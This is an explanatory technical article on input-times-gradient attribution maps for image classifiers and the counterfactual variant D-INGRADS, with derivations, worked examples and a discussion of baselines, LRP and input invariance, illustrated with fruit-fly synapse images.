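# Input-times-gradient attribution and its counterfactual version for comparing two classes

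## Classifiers, gradients and counterfactual images

Input times gradient is a method for finding which parts of an image a neural network's classification depends on. It scores each pixel by multiplying its value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes as that pixel changes. A later variant, D-INGRADS, scores the differences between a real image and an altered copy that the network puts in another class.

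*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) introduced D-INGRADS, and one of its data sets illustrates why the method is useful. The data set contains electron microscope images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, from the brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Each synapse releases a neurotransmitter, a small molecule that carries the signal across. A trained network can identify the neurotransmitter from the image with high accuracy, but human experts cannot. The training labels come from laboratory experiments that identified the neurotransmitter for some synapses. *What's in a QuAC?*, an illustrated account by Funke Lab, the research group behind the work, puts the number of synapses in the fly's brain at hundreds of millions, far too many to test one by one.

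If a network labels a photograph "duck" and a heatmap highlights the beak, anyone can see that the heatmap is at least plausible. People can't judge the synapse heatmaps this way, because nobody knows which visual features distinguish the classes.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale image and three for a colour one, and puts out one number per class. These raw numbers are the *logits*. They can have any size and either sign, and a function that goes by the name of *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

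$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network that distinguishes three neurotransmitters gives an image a logit of 3 for dopamine, 1 for acetylcholine and 0 for GABA. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

If the acetylcholine and GABA logits each fall by 1 and dopamine's stays the same, the probability of dopamine rises to 0.94. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for images that a network would rate as highly typical of a class. They maximised the class's logit because its probability can be raised just by lowering the other classes' logits. Eckstein and colleagues instead write the classifier's output as probabilities. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*,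 a tutorial on gradient-based explanations, let one symbol stand for either, so it helps to check which one a formula means.

The *gradient* of such an output is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. Raise one pixel by a tiny amount, leave the rest alone, and divide the change in the output by the change in the pixel. As the amount shrinks towards zero, the ratio settles on the slope, which mathematicians write $\partial f / \partial x_k$ for pixel $k$. The synapse images measure 128 by 128 pixels, so the gradient of one logit has 16,384 entries and forms a picture of its own. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel a little would raise the score, and a negative entry means that it would lower it. Where the entry is near zero, the output hardly responds at all. (Nobody has to nudge 16,384 pixels in turn. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes slopes during training, yields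 all of them in a single backward pass.)

A deep network's gradient at one image may look nothing like its gradient at another, because the network is far from linear. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the gradient consists of the weights and is the same for every image.

### Estimating a change from a slope

With a starting value and a slope, one can estimate what a function does nearby. The first-order Taylor approximation does this in the simplest way there is, by assuming that the slope stays as it was at the start:

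$$f(a + h) \approx f(a) + f'(a)\,h$$

The slope is computed at the *expansion point* $a$, and $h$ is the step away from $a$. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has value 9 and slope 6 at $a = 3$.

| Step $h$ | Estimate, $9 + 6h$ | True value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| −3 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

The *remainder* is the true value minus the estimate. For this function it equals $h^2$, so a step ten times as long makes the remainder a hundred times as large. In the last row, where the step goes back to zero, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for the square of a real number.

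For an image $x$ the approximation has one term per pixel, with $\Delta_k$ for the change in pixel $k$:

$$f(x + \Delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\Delta_k$$

With many variables, the remainder also includes their joint effects. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ equals 1 when both variables are 1, and both slopes there are 1. If each variable increases by 1, the slopes give an estimate of 3, but the true value is 4. The missing 1 comes from the two changes happening together, which slopes for one input at a time don't capture. Edges and textures are relations among pixels, so there is little reason to expect this part of the remainder to be small when an image changes a lot.

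### Attribution maps and baselines

An *attribution map* is an array of scores for how important each input pixel is to the classifier's output, usually displayed as a heatmap. The maps discussed here come from *post hoc* methods, which explain an existing network instead of building an interpretable one from the start. They are also *local*, because each one explains the output for a single image and not the network's general behaviour.

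In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) illustrate the difference between local and general explanations with a data set of 150 iris flowers, each described by four measurements. Their classifier separates *Iris versicolor* from two other species, and they explain its decision about a flower by the gradient of a class probability at that flower's measurements. The classifier itself had no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. The gradients showed that an *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and an *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set could put petal size first, but it would not show that petal size matters in opposite directions for the two species.

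Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large image networks, using the logit instead of the probability. They started from the linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. For a deep network, they took the first-order approximation around the given image and used its slopes as weights. The absolute values of the gradient form the *saliency map*. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) traces scores of this kind back to work by Dimopoulos and colleagues in 1995.

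Researchers next multiplied the gradient by the input, apparently for text before images. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) tried to pick out the sentences that convey a film review's verdict. A text network represents each word by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Denil and colleagues scored a word by multiplying its embedding, entry by entry, with the gradient at that embedding and adding up the products. They derived this score by differentiating the training loss with respect to an indicator of which word occurs, and never called it input times gradient, but the arithmetic is the same. When they kept up to a fifth of each review's sentences, chosen by the same kind of score for whole sentences, a simple reference classifier got 82.84% of the reviews right, against 83.04% on the full texts and 73.20% on random sentences.

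Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps for images, and they connected the product with the Taylor approximation. Their evidence for the improvement was a set of side-by-side pictures, and they were mainly interested in the product as a rival to their own method, DeepLIFT.

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the given image with its activity on a reference input, called the *baseline*. Attribution in general involves such a comparison, because a pixel's contribution is large only relative to something in which that contribution is missing. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that every method that divides an output among the input features needs a baseline, explicitly or implicitly. They list the usual candidates as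 an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or something fitted to the material, such as a blurred copy of the image. They also conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and the baseline is among the assumptions most easily overlooked.

The all-zero image is the common choice because, according to Eckstein and colleagues, people assume that it represents a neutral input. Whether it does depends on the case. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so an all-zero image stood for the average training picture rather than a black one. For synapses, it is hard to say how a blank image would be neutral between neurotransmitters, since none of them has synapses that look blank.

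### Counterfactual images

Another approach explains a decision by describing what would have changed it. It also began with text. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost worked with documents, where every word is a feature and the number of features is very large. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes theirs as the earliest known counterfactual explanations for classifiers and restates their definition of an explanation as a minimal set of features whose removal changes the predicted class. In its example, a model classifies a man named Sam as male from the films he has liked. The explanation is "Die Hard", "Taxi Driver" and "Mission Impossible", because removing those three changes the prediction.

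To find such a set in a linear model, Martens and Provost ranked the words by coefficient times value and worked down from the top, according to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The coefficients of a linear model are its gradient, so the first counterfactual method already used input times gradient, at least in the one case where the first-order approximation is exact.

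The general form of the idea comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without learning how the lender's model works inside. Martens and Provost could only delete words, whereas Wachter and colleagues allow any change to any variable, including continuous ones such as income or the brightness of a pixel. They look for the smallest change that would give the other outcome, and call the result the "closest possible world", a term from philosophy.

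For images, it is harder to ensure that a counterfactual is possible than that it is close to the original. The smallest change that flips a network's classification of a photograph is often barely visible. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues regard them as counterfactuals under another name. They suggest that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Their search also produced impossible values for the records of law students, where race was coded as 0 or 1 but the search returned 0.3 and −0.4. It is easy to clamp a variable to 0 or 1, but nobody can write down the corresponding rule for what makes a grid of pixels an image of a synapse. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals for natural images would need further research before anyone could rely on them as explanations.

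A *counterfactual image* is a real image changed so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. To serve as an explanation, it should also look like a genuine member of that class. The usual notation is $x_R$ for the real image, which the classifier puts in class $i$, and $x_C$ for the counterfactual image, which it puts in class $j$.

Such a pair makes it possible to separate two questions that are easy to run together:

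- Which pixels matter for this class?
- Which differences between these two images matter for telling these two classes apart?

A heatmap for the acetylcholine class may be right to cover the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells, because the cleft may well affect the acetylcholine score. But dopamine synapses have clefts too. If the cleft looks the same in the acetylcholine and dopamine images, it can't be what separates them, and if it looks different, a heatmap over the acetylcholine image alone won't show how. Funke Lab describes this frustration with ordinary attribution methods. Some highlighted the entire synapse, and even when the highlighted region looked sensible, the methods didn't show why it was important.

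The method that generates the counterfactual image may also change details that are irrelevant to the class, and subtracting one image from the other shows these changes too. Attribution is still needed to identify which differences the classifier responds to.

Eckstein and colleagues combined the two traditions in 2021. They name a 2020 method by Wang and Vasconcelos as the closest to theirs. That method combines three attribution maps and uses a real photograph from the other class as its second image. Two real photographs will usually differ in orientation, lighting and background as well as in class. Eckstein and colleagues instead generate the second image from the first, expecting most of the remaining differences to be relevant to the classification. They then use the generated image as the baseline in place of the blank image.

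## Input times gradient as a first-order estimate

The derivation of input times gradient estimates how much a classifier's output would change if every pixel went to zero, leaving a blank image. The formula itself does not include this blank image.

### The derivation

Take the image $x$ itself as the expansion point and step from there to the all-zero image. Pixel $k$ then changes by $\Delta_k = 0 - x_k = -x_k$, and the first-order approximation becomes

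$$f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x)$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x)$$

The left side is the difference between the output on the image and the output on the zero image. The right side is a sum with one term per pixel, and each term is that pixel's score. The scores should add up to roughly that difference.

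The accuracy of the estimate depends on the function, because the step from the image to zero is as large as the image. In the earlier example of $x^2$ at 3, the score is 18, but the function drops by only 9.

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) gives this derivation as its first theorem. The proof rewrites the score $x_k\,\partial f/\partial x_k$ as $(x_k - 0)\,\partial f/\partial x_k$, a first-order term with a baseline of zero. It has a sign error, because the paper elsewhere defines the step as baseline minus image, which would reverse the sign of every score. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gets the sign right by expanding $f(0)$ at the image and then moving the terms to the other side, as above.

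### The expansion point is the image, not zero

Eckstein and colleagues describe input times gradient as motivated by a first-order Taylor expansion "around the zero point". Read literally, that means taking the gradient at zero and stepping out to the image:

$$f(x) \approx f(0) + \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(0)$$

But the formula they print next to this description uses the gradient at $x$. The gradient at zero is the same for every image, so a method that used it would apply one fixed set of weights to all of them, as if the network were linear. In input times gradient, zero is the baseline and the image is the expansion point. This distinction matters because Eckstein and colleagues obtain D-INGRADS by choosing a new expansion point.

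The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues shows how easily the two get mixed up. Their general framework expands the network at the baseline, but their proof for input times gradient switches to an expansion at the image. An example of theirs makes the consequences visible. A model scores how much a scene looks like a study room from three inputs, each 1 if the object is there and 0 if not:

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

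The book counts for 3 by itself, and all three objects together add another 2. The output is 5 with everything present and 0 with nothing present, so there are 5 points to divide.

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient (gradient at the scene) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Same product, gradient at zero | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

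The Shapley value, from game theory, splits a joint effect equally among the inputs that take part in it. Input times gradient instead counts the joint effect of 2 three times, once for each object, because removing any one of them would eliminate it. Taking the gradient at the zero input misses the joint effect, because adding a desk to an empty room does nothing.

Deng and colleagues summarise input times gradient as allocating only the independent effect of each variable and no interactions. In this example, the desk has no independent effect, but input times gradient gives it a score of 2. Their summary describes the second row of the table much better than the first. It is true of the actual method only if "independent effect" means the first-order term at the image, as it does in their proof. But that term already contains interactions with whatever else is in the image.

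### When the scores add up exactly

The approximation is exact for a network that uses *ReLU* as its activation function and has no *biases*. With ReLU, which most image classifiers use, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A bias is a constant that neurons usually add to the weighted sum.

Then halving the brightness of the image halves every weighted sum in the first layer. A positive sum stays positive and a negative one stays negative, so every neuron's output halves too, and the same happens in each later layer up to the logits. (Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of neighbouring values, also respects this.) In general, for any positive number $\alpha$,

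$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$$

Functions with this property are *homogeneous* of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and then setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$\sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x) = f(x)$$

Since $f(0) = 0$ in such a network, the pixel scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(0)$. A first-order estimate is wrong only when slopes change, and here they stay the same because no ReLU switches on or off as the image fades to black.

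(Strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no Taylor expansion where a neuron is just about to switch, and Deng and colleagues suggest thinking of a smooth approximation to ReLU instead. The argument from homogeneity doesn't need one.)

This applies to logits but not to probabilities, which aren't homogeneous. On the zero image, a network without biases gives every class the same logit and therefore the same probability, and doubling the logits doesn't double the probabilities.

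With biases, halving the image no longer halves the logits, but halving the image and all the biases together still does. So one can treat the biases $b_m$ as extra inputs and repeat the argument:

$$f(x) = \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x) + \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}(x)$$

The second sum is the part of the logit that the pixel scores leave out. Some of it may be present on the zero image as well, and subtracting $f(0)$ removes that part. The error that remains is

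$$f(x) - f(0) - \sum_k x_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x) = \sum_m b_m \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}(x) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_m}(0)\right]$$

So the scores are still exact if the biases affect the logit in the same way on the image and on the black picture, for example when the same neurons are active on both. The score is not exact for a single neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. Its output is 2 at $x = 3$ and 0 at $x = 0$, but the score at $x = 3$ is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The score exceeds the change in output by 1 because the bias of −1 lowers the output at $x = 3$ but has no effect at $x = 0$, where the neuron is off.

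Most networks used in practice fall outside the exact case. In the classifiers of Eckstein and colleagues, each convolution in the main architecture feeds into batch normalisation, which after training multiplies its input by one constant and adds another. The added constant acts as a bias. Eckstein and colleagues also differentiate probabilities rather than logits. For either reason, the scores in their experiments need not sum to any particular value.

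Deng and colleagues measured the error of the second-order approximation in 2020 on small networks that they had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Unlike input times gradient, this approximation includes terms for curvature and for pairs of pixels. Its average error was still 8.4% of the change in output for a fully connected three-layer network and 42% for a three-layer convolutional one.

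They also tested how well the scores predict what happens when someone removes a square patch from the image. They measured this with *infidelity*, the average squared error of the prediction. On the same convolutional network, it was 0.48 for first-order scores and 0.27 for second-order ones. On a convolutional network with a different activation function, the two were closer, at 0.84 and 0.75. These networks are tiny by current standards and don't use ReLU, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the error would be in a large ReLU classifier. But they show that a first-order estimate can be quite inaccurate even on simple black-and-white digits.

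### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, looks like a quite different method. It starts with the logit as the total amount of "relevance" and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them put into its weighted sum. Write $a_j$ for the output of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ for the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ for the sum that neuron $k$ computes. The share that $k$ passes down to $j$ is

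$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon}\,R_k$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. This version of the method is LRP-ε.

Suppose the relevance of neuron $k$ equals its output times its gradient, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. This holds at the top of the network, where the relevance is the logit itself. If $k$ is an active ReLU neuron, its output equals its sum, $a_k = z_k$. With $\varepsilon$ negligible, $a_k$ and $z_k$ cancel, and the share that $k$ passes to $j$ is $a_j\,w_{jk}\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. An inactive neuron passes down neither relevance nor gradient. By the chain rule, the shares that $j$ receives add up to $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$, which has the same form one layer further down. At the bottom, the $a_j$ are the pixels, so the relevance of a pixel is its value times its gradient.

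So on a ReLU network LRP-ε and input times gradient produce the same map, provided that:

- the relevance starts from a logit and not from a probability;
- $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore;
- either the network has no biases, or the denominator includes them.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trace the equivalence to their own earlier work and to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. Deng and colleagues (2023) rely on a 2018 proof by Ancona and colleagues.

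Sarpong and Commey limit the result to networks without biases, while Deng and colleagues' 2023 theorem requires ReLU but doesn't mention biases. The derivation above also works with biases if $z_k$ includes them. The biases then absorb part of the relevance, so the pixels no longer account for the whole logit. If the denominator leaves the biases out, $a_k$ and $z_k$ don't cancel and the maps differ.

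The activation function matters more, because the cancellation relies on a ReLU neuron's output divided by its sum being equal to its slope (both are 1 when the neuron is active). For a sigmoid, which is S-shaped, a sum of 1 gives an output of 0.731 and a slope of 0.197, so the two methods give different scores. Deng and colleagues left LRP-ε out of their 2020 benchmark because they considered it equivalent to input times gradient. That's reasonable for the ReLU networks they tested on photographs, but some of their digit networks used sigmoids. They also judged LRP-ε to have a lower approximation error than input times gradient, which can't be right when the two maps are identical.

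When LRP-ε and input times gradient produce similar heatmaps for a ReLU network, the agreement doesn't independently confirm either method, because they share the same faults.

### A three-pixel example

Imagine an image with just three pixels and a classifier with two classes, $i$ and $j$. The logit of class $j$ minus the logit of class $i$ is

$$g = 2 - 4p_1 + 0 \cdot p_2 + p_3$$

A bright $p_1$ is strong evidence for class $i$, $p_2$ makes no difference, and a bright $p_3$, which is a background pixel, is mild evidence for class $j$. The real image is $(1, 0.2, 1)$, so $g = 2 - 4 + 1 = -1$.

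With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ of the difference between the logits. The probability of class $i$ is $\sigma(-g) = \sigma(1) = 0.731$. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$ here. Multiplying this slope by the coefficients of $-g$ gives the gradient of the probability.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient of class-$i$ probability | Value × gradient | Absolute score |
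|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 1 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| $p_2$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $p_3$ | 1 | −0.197 | −0.197 | 0.197 |

The signed products add up to 0.590. On the zero image, $g = 2$ and the probability of class $i$ is 0.119, so the true difference is 0.612, close to the estimate. The estimate is exact for the logit difference $-g$, because the products 4, 0 and −1 add up to 3, and $-g$ also rises by 3, from −2 on the zero image to 1 on the real one.

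Note that the classifier isn't neutral about the zero image at all. It puts it in class $j$ with a probability of 0.881.

The background pixel $p_3$ gets a fifth of the total absolute score. This is correct as a comparison with a black background, because a bright background does lower the probability of class $i$ relative to a black one. But the score doesn't help someone who wants to know what distinguishes this image from a class-$j$ image with the same bright background. D-INGRADS would give $p_3$ a score of zero in that case.

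### Choices that change the map

Two people can both report an input-times-gradient map of the same image and have computed different things.

Nielsen and colleagues define the method with signed scores, whereas Eckstein and colleagues take the absolute value. In the three-pixel example, the absolute value hides that $p_3$ is evidence against class $i$. The absolute scores add up to 0.983, which no longer estimates the difference of 0.612. However, Eckstein and colleagues use their maps to select a region to copy from one image to another, and for that purpose a pixel matters whether its score is positive or negative.

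Each pixel in a colour image has three values and therefore three products, which must be combined to give the pixel a single score. Adding them preserves the link with the Taylor approximation, and Denil and colleagues did the same with the entries of a word's embedding. But products with opposite signs can cancel. A pixel with products of 0.4 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.1 for blue scores zero if the products are added, and 0.8 if their absolute values are added. Eckstein and colleagues didn't face this choice because their networks take grey-scale images.

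The least visible choice is between logit and probability. Sarpong and Commey define the output to explain as the logit, unlike Eckstein and colleagues. The gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial x_k} = P_i \left( \frac{\partial S_i}{\partial x_k} - \sum_c P_c \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_k} \right)$$

The gradient of a class's probability is that probability multiplied by the difference between the gradient of the class's logit and a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. A pixel that raises all logits equally does not change the probability, so it scores zero in a map of the probability, but it can still score highly in a map of the logit.

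The three-pixel example specifies only the difference between the logits, and many networks have that difference. In one of them, the logits are $S_i = 4p_1$ and $S_j = 2 + p_3$. In another, both logits have an extra $5p_2$. The two networks assign the same probabilities to every image.

| Output to explain | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class $i$, without the extra term | 4 | 0 | 0 |
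| Logit of class $i$, with the extra term | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of class $i$, either network (absolute) | 0.786 | 0 | 0.197 |

The logit map can give a score to a pixel that has no influence on the decision, and it can miss a pixel that affects the decision through the other class's logit. This is a reason to use the probability, or the difference between the two logits, to tell two classes apart.

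The drawback of using the probability is that the whole gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes certain, which is one form of saturation. With two classes, the gradient is scaled by the factor $P_i(1 - P_i)$, which is 0.197 in the example but only 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99. In this two-class case, the factor scales the scores of all pixels in an image equally without changing their ranking, but it makes scores hard to compare between images.

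### Pixels with the value zero

A pixel whose value is zero scores zero, no matter how large its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues repeat a criticism from earlier work that multiplying by the input restricts attribution to non-zero inputs without justification.

Storing the first pixel of the example as a photographic negative, $q_1 = 1 - p_1$, shows how much this can distort the map. The logit difference becomes $g = -2 + 4q_1 + p_3$, and the real image becomes $(0, 0.2, 1)$. The classification is unchanged, with $g$ still −1 and the probability still 0.731. But the decisive pixel now has the value zero, so it scores zero, and only the background pixel has a nonzero score.

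Values close to zero have the same problem to a lesser degree. Deng and colleagues (2020) noted that with a black baseline and pixel values from 0 to 255, the step from the baseline is about 255 for white pixels and almost zero for black ones. A map will therefore score white areas higher even if the object is black. In their example, integrated gradients scores the bright parts of a corgi photograph far higher than the dark parts. This method averages the gradients along the path from the baseline to the image, but that doesn't fix the problem because it then multiplies the average by the step.

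Deng and colleagues consider a baseline that differs from the image by the same amount at every pixel, which would treat dark and bright pixels alike. They reject it because adding a constant to all the pixels usually doesn't change the network's output, so there would be no difference in output to explain. Multiplying every gradient by the same number would also only rescale the gradient, which would reduce input times gradient to a signed saliency map.

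The problem is worst when a class depends on something absent from the image. Eckstein and colleagues built a synthetic data set to test this case. Each image shows two of three shapes (triangles, squares and discs), and the classifier has to identify the missing one. If no discs are present, the evidence is partly in the empty space where discs could have been. The gradient there may be large, since drawing something in that space could change the answer. But if the data set stores the empty background as zero, input times gradient gives that space an attribution of zero regardless of the gradient.

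### Adding a constant to every image

Zero also doesn't always represent black, because some programs store pixel values from 0 to 1, others from −1 to 1, and others subtract the average training image. Kindermans and colleagues tested how such choices affect attribution maps when the classifier's outputs stay the same.

They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then they made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. They didn't train it. They copied all the weights and changed only the biases in the first layer. If $m$ is the constant that they added to the images (here −1 at every pixel) and $w$ holds a neuron's weights, the new bias is $b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$. The neuron then computes

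$$w^T(x + m) + b_1 - w^T m = w^T x + b_1$$

This is what it computed before, so the two networks are in the same state from the first layer onwards, with the same outputs, the same accuracy of 98.3% and the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an attribution method should also give the same map for both, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

The bare gradient passes, as do guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which also don't multiply by the input. Input times gradient fails because it multiplies the same gradient by $x_k$ in the first network and by $x_k - 1$ in the second. In the first network, the black background scores zero and the white strokes get the score. In the second, the pure white parts of the strokes have the value zero, so they score zero and the background gets the score.

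Other methods that use a baseline had mixed results when Kindermans and colleagues tested them on two shifts, the shift by −1 and one that added a checkerboard image to every digit.

| Method and baseline | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | fails | fails |
| Integrated gradients, all zeros | fails | fails |
| Integrated gradients, black image | passes | fails |
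| Deep Taylor decomposition, all zeros (equivalent to LRP) | fails | fails |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution | passes | passes |

Deep Taylor decomposition distributes the output backwards as LRP does, but with a separate reference point for each neuron. PatternAttribution derives these reference points from how the training data vary, which doesn't change when a constant is added to all the data.

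In a last test, they chose the constant to produce a map of their own design, a drawing of a cat. With $m_k = \hat{s}_k / (\partial f/\partial x_k) - x_k$, the shifted pixel times its gradient equals $\hat{s}_k$ for any target map $\hat{s}$. Even when they limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible, the maps from input times gradient, LRP and both versions of integrated gradients still showed a cat as the reason for classifying a digit. Kindermans and colleagues concede that anyone would notice a cat, but doubt that people would notice the equivalent in audio or text.

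The two maps compare the digit with different pictures, because the all-zero image is black to the first network and white to the second. The maps therefore need not agree, and their disagreement doesn't show that the first is true and the second false. The three-pixel example is an extreme case. If we subtract 1 from every pixel and correct the constant, $g$ becomes $-1 - 4q_1 + q_3$, where $q$ stands for the shifted values. The real image is now $(0, -0.8, 0)$, and all three scores are zero. These scores are correct for the new comparison, because the zero image now represents three white pixels, and the classifier gives those the same probability as the real image.

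The experiment does show that the storage format determines the baseline that input times gradient uses for comparison. The black image passes the first test because Kindermans and colleagues looked up the darkest value again after the shift, so the baseline moved with the data. It fails the checkerboard test because a uniform image can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. A baseline shifted in the same way as the images would have passed both tests, because the shift $m$ cancels in $(x + m) - (x_0 + m)$.

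Kindermans and colleagues mention normalising the data to undo the shift as another remedy. This would have fixed the problem for many of the methods they tested, but they regard it as a repair for one kind of transformation, not a general solution. It also doesn't help pixels that lie at the new zero. If the normalisation subtracts the average image, a pixel of average brightness always scores zero.

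### From sensitivity to contribution

The best argument for multiplying by the input, despite the problems it causes, is that a gradient and a contribution are different things. Suppose apples cost 50 cents each and melons 3 euros, and someone buys twenty apples and one melon. The gradient of the bill with respect to the quantities is the list of prices, so melons rank first. But the apples contribute 10 euros to the total and the melon only 3. Each contribution is the quantity multiplied by the price, which is input times gradient.

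Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, divide attribution methods into two groups. The first, which includes the bare gradient, measures how the output responds to tiny changes around the image. The second, which includes input times gradient, analyses the difference in output between the image and a baseline. By this standard, it's no defect that the map depends on the baseline, because the method is meant to explain a difference from that baseline.

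The method may also be popular because its heatmaps look sharper. In the same paper, Deng and colleagues give this as the purpose of multiplying by the input. Nielsen and colleagues describe the input as a filter that doesn't depend on the model and may reduce noise. If so, part of what looks convincing in the map is the input image itself, which would be visible even if the gradient were meaningless. Researchers have tested for this by randomising the network's weights.

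The comparison with the shopping bill also assumes that the price per item is constant and that zero means absence, which may not hold for a classifier. A network's gradient can change as the input moves towards zero, and a pixel value of zero can mean black, grey or white. In MNIST digits with values from 0 to 1, zero does mean "no ink", so it makes sense to ask how much each inked pixel contributes. But a 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the ink it lacks on the left, and those blank pixels score zero.

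## Taking the gradient at a counterfactual image

Turning the 3 into an 8 adds ink on the left where the 3 was blank, so the difference between the two images is large at those pixels. D-INGRADS multiplies the gradient by this difference instead of by the image, so a pixel that is blank in only one of the images can get a nonzero score.

### The derivation

Write $f_j$ for the classifier's output for class $j$. Take the counterfactual image $x_C$ as the expansion point and step back to the real image $x_R$. Pixel $k$ then changes by $(x_R - x_C)_k$, and the first-order approximation is

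$$f_j(x_R) \approx f_j(x_C) + \sum_k \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}(x_C)\,(x_R - x_C)_k$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$f_j(x_C) - f_j(x_R) \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}(x_C)\,(x_C - x_R)_k$$

The left side is the amount by which the class-$j$ output is higher on the counterfactual than on the real image. The right side divides an estimate of that amount among the pixels. Eckstein and colleagues take the absolute value of each pixel's term:

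$$\text{D-INGRADS}_k(x_R, x_C) = \left|\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}(x_C)\,(x_C - x_R)_k\right|$$

(They print the formula with a dot between the gradient and the difference. Read as an inner product, this would give one number for the whole image, so the dot has to mean multiplication pixel by pixel.)

If $x_R$ is the all-zero image, the formula reduces to ordinary input times gradient for the image $x_C$ and class $j$. The real image therefore replaces zero as the baseline. Eckstein and colleagues instead call the counterfactual the baseline, although their formula uses it as the expansion point and subtracts the real image from it.

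Later work from the same group does use the counterfactual as the baseline. Funke Lab defines a version of integrated gradients that starts from the generated image and explains the class of the real one. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, used a modified DeepLIFT with the counterfactual as the reference, which they call neutral. The counterfactual is not neutral, since the classifier confidently puts it in another class. The comparison is useful because one image is an example of class $i$ and the other an example of class $j$.

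The change of baseline can also be seen as treating the difference between the images as the input. Define $h(d) = f_j(x_R + d)$, where $d$ is the change added to the real image. Applying input times gradient to $h$ at $d = x_C - x_R$ gives exactly the D-INGRADS scores before the absolute value is taken. The *Input X Gradient* routine in Captum, an attribution library, has no baseline setting, but it accepts any modification of the model's function, so a user can compute these scores by giving it $h$ and the difference image.

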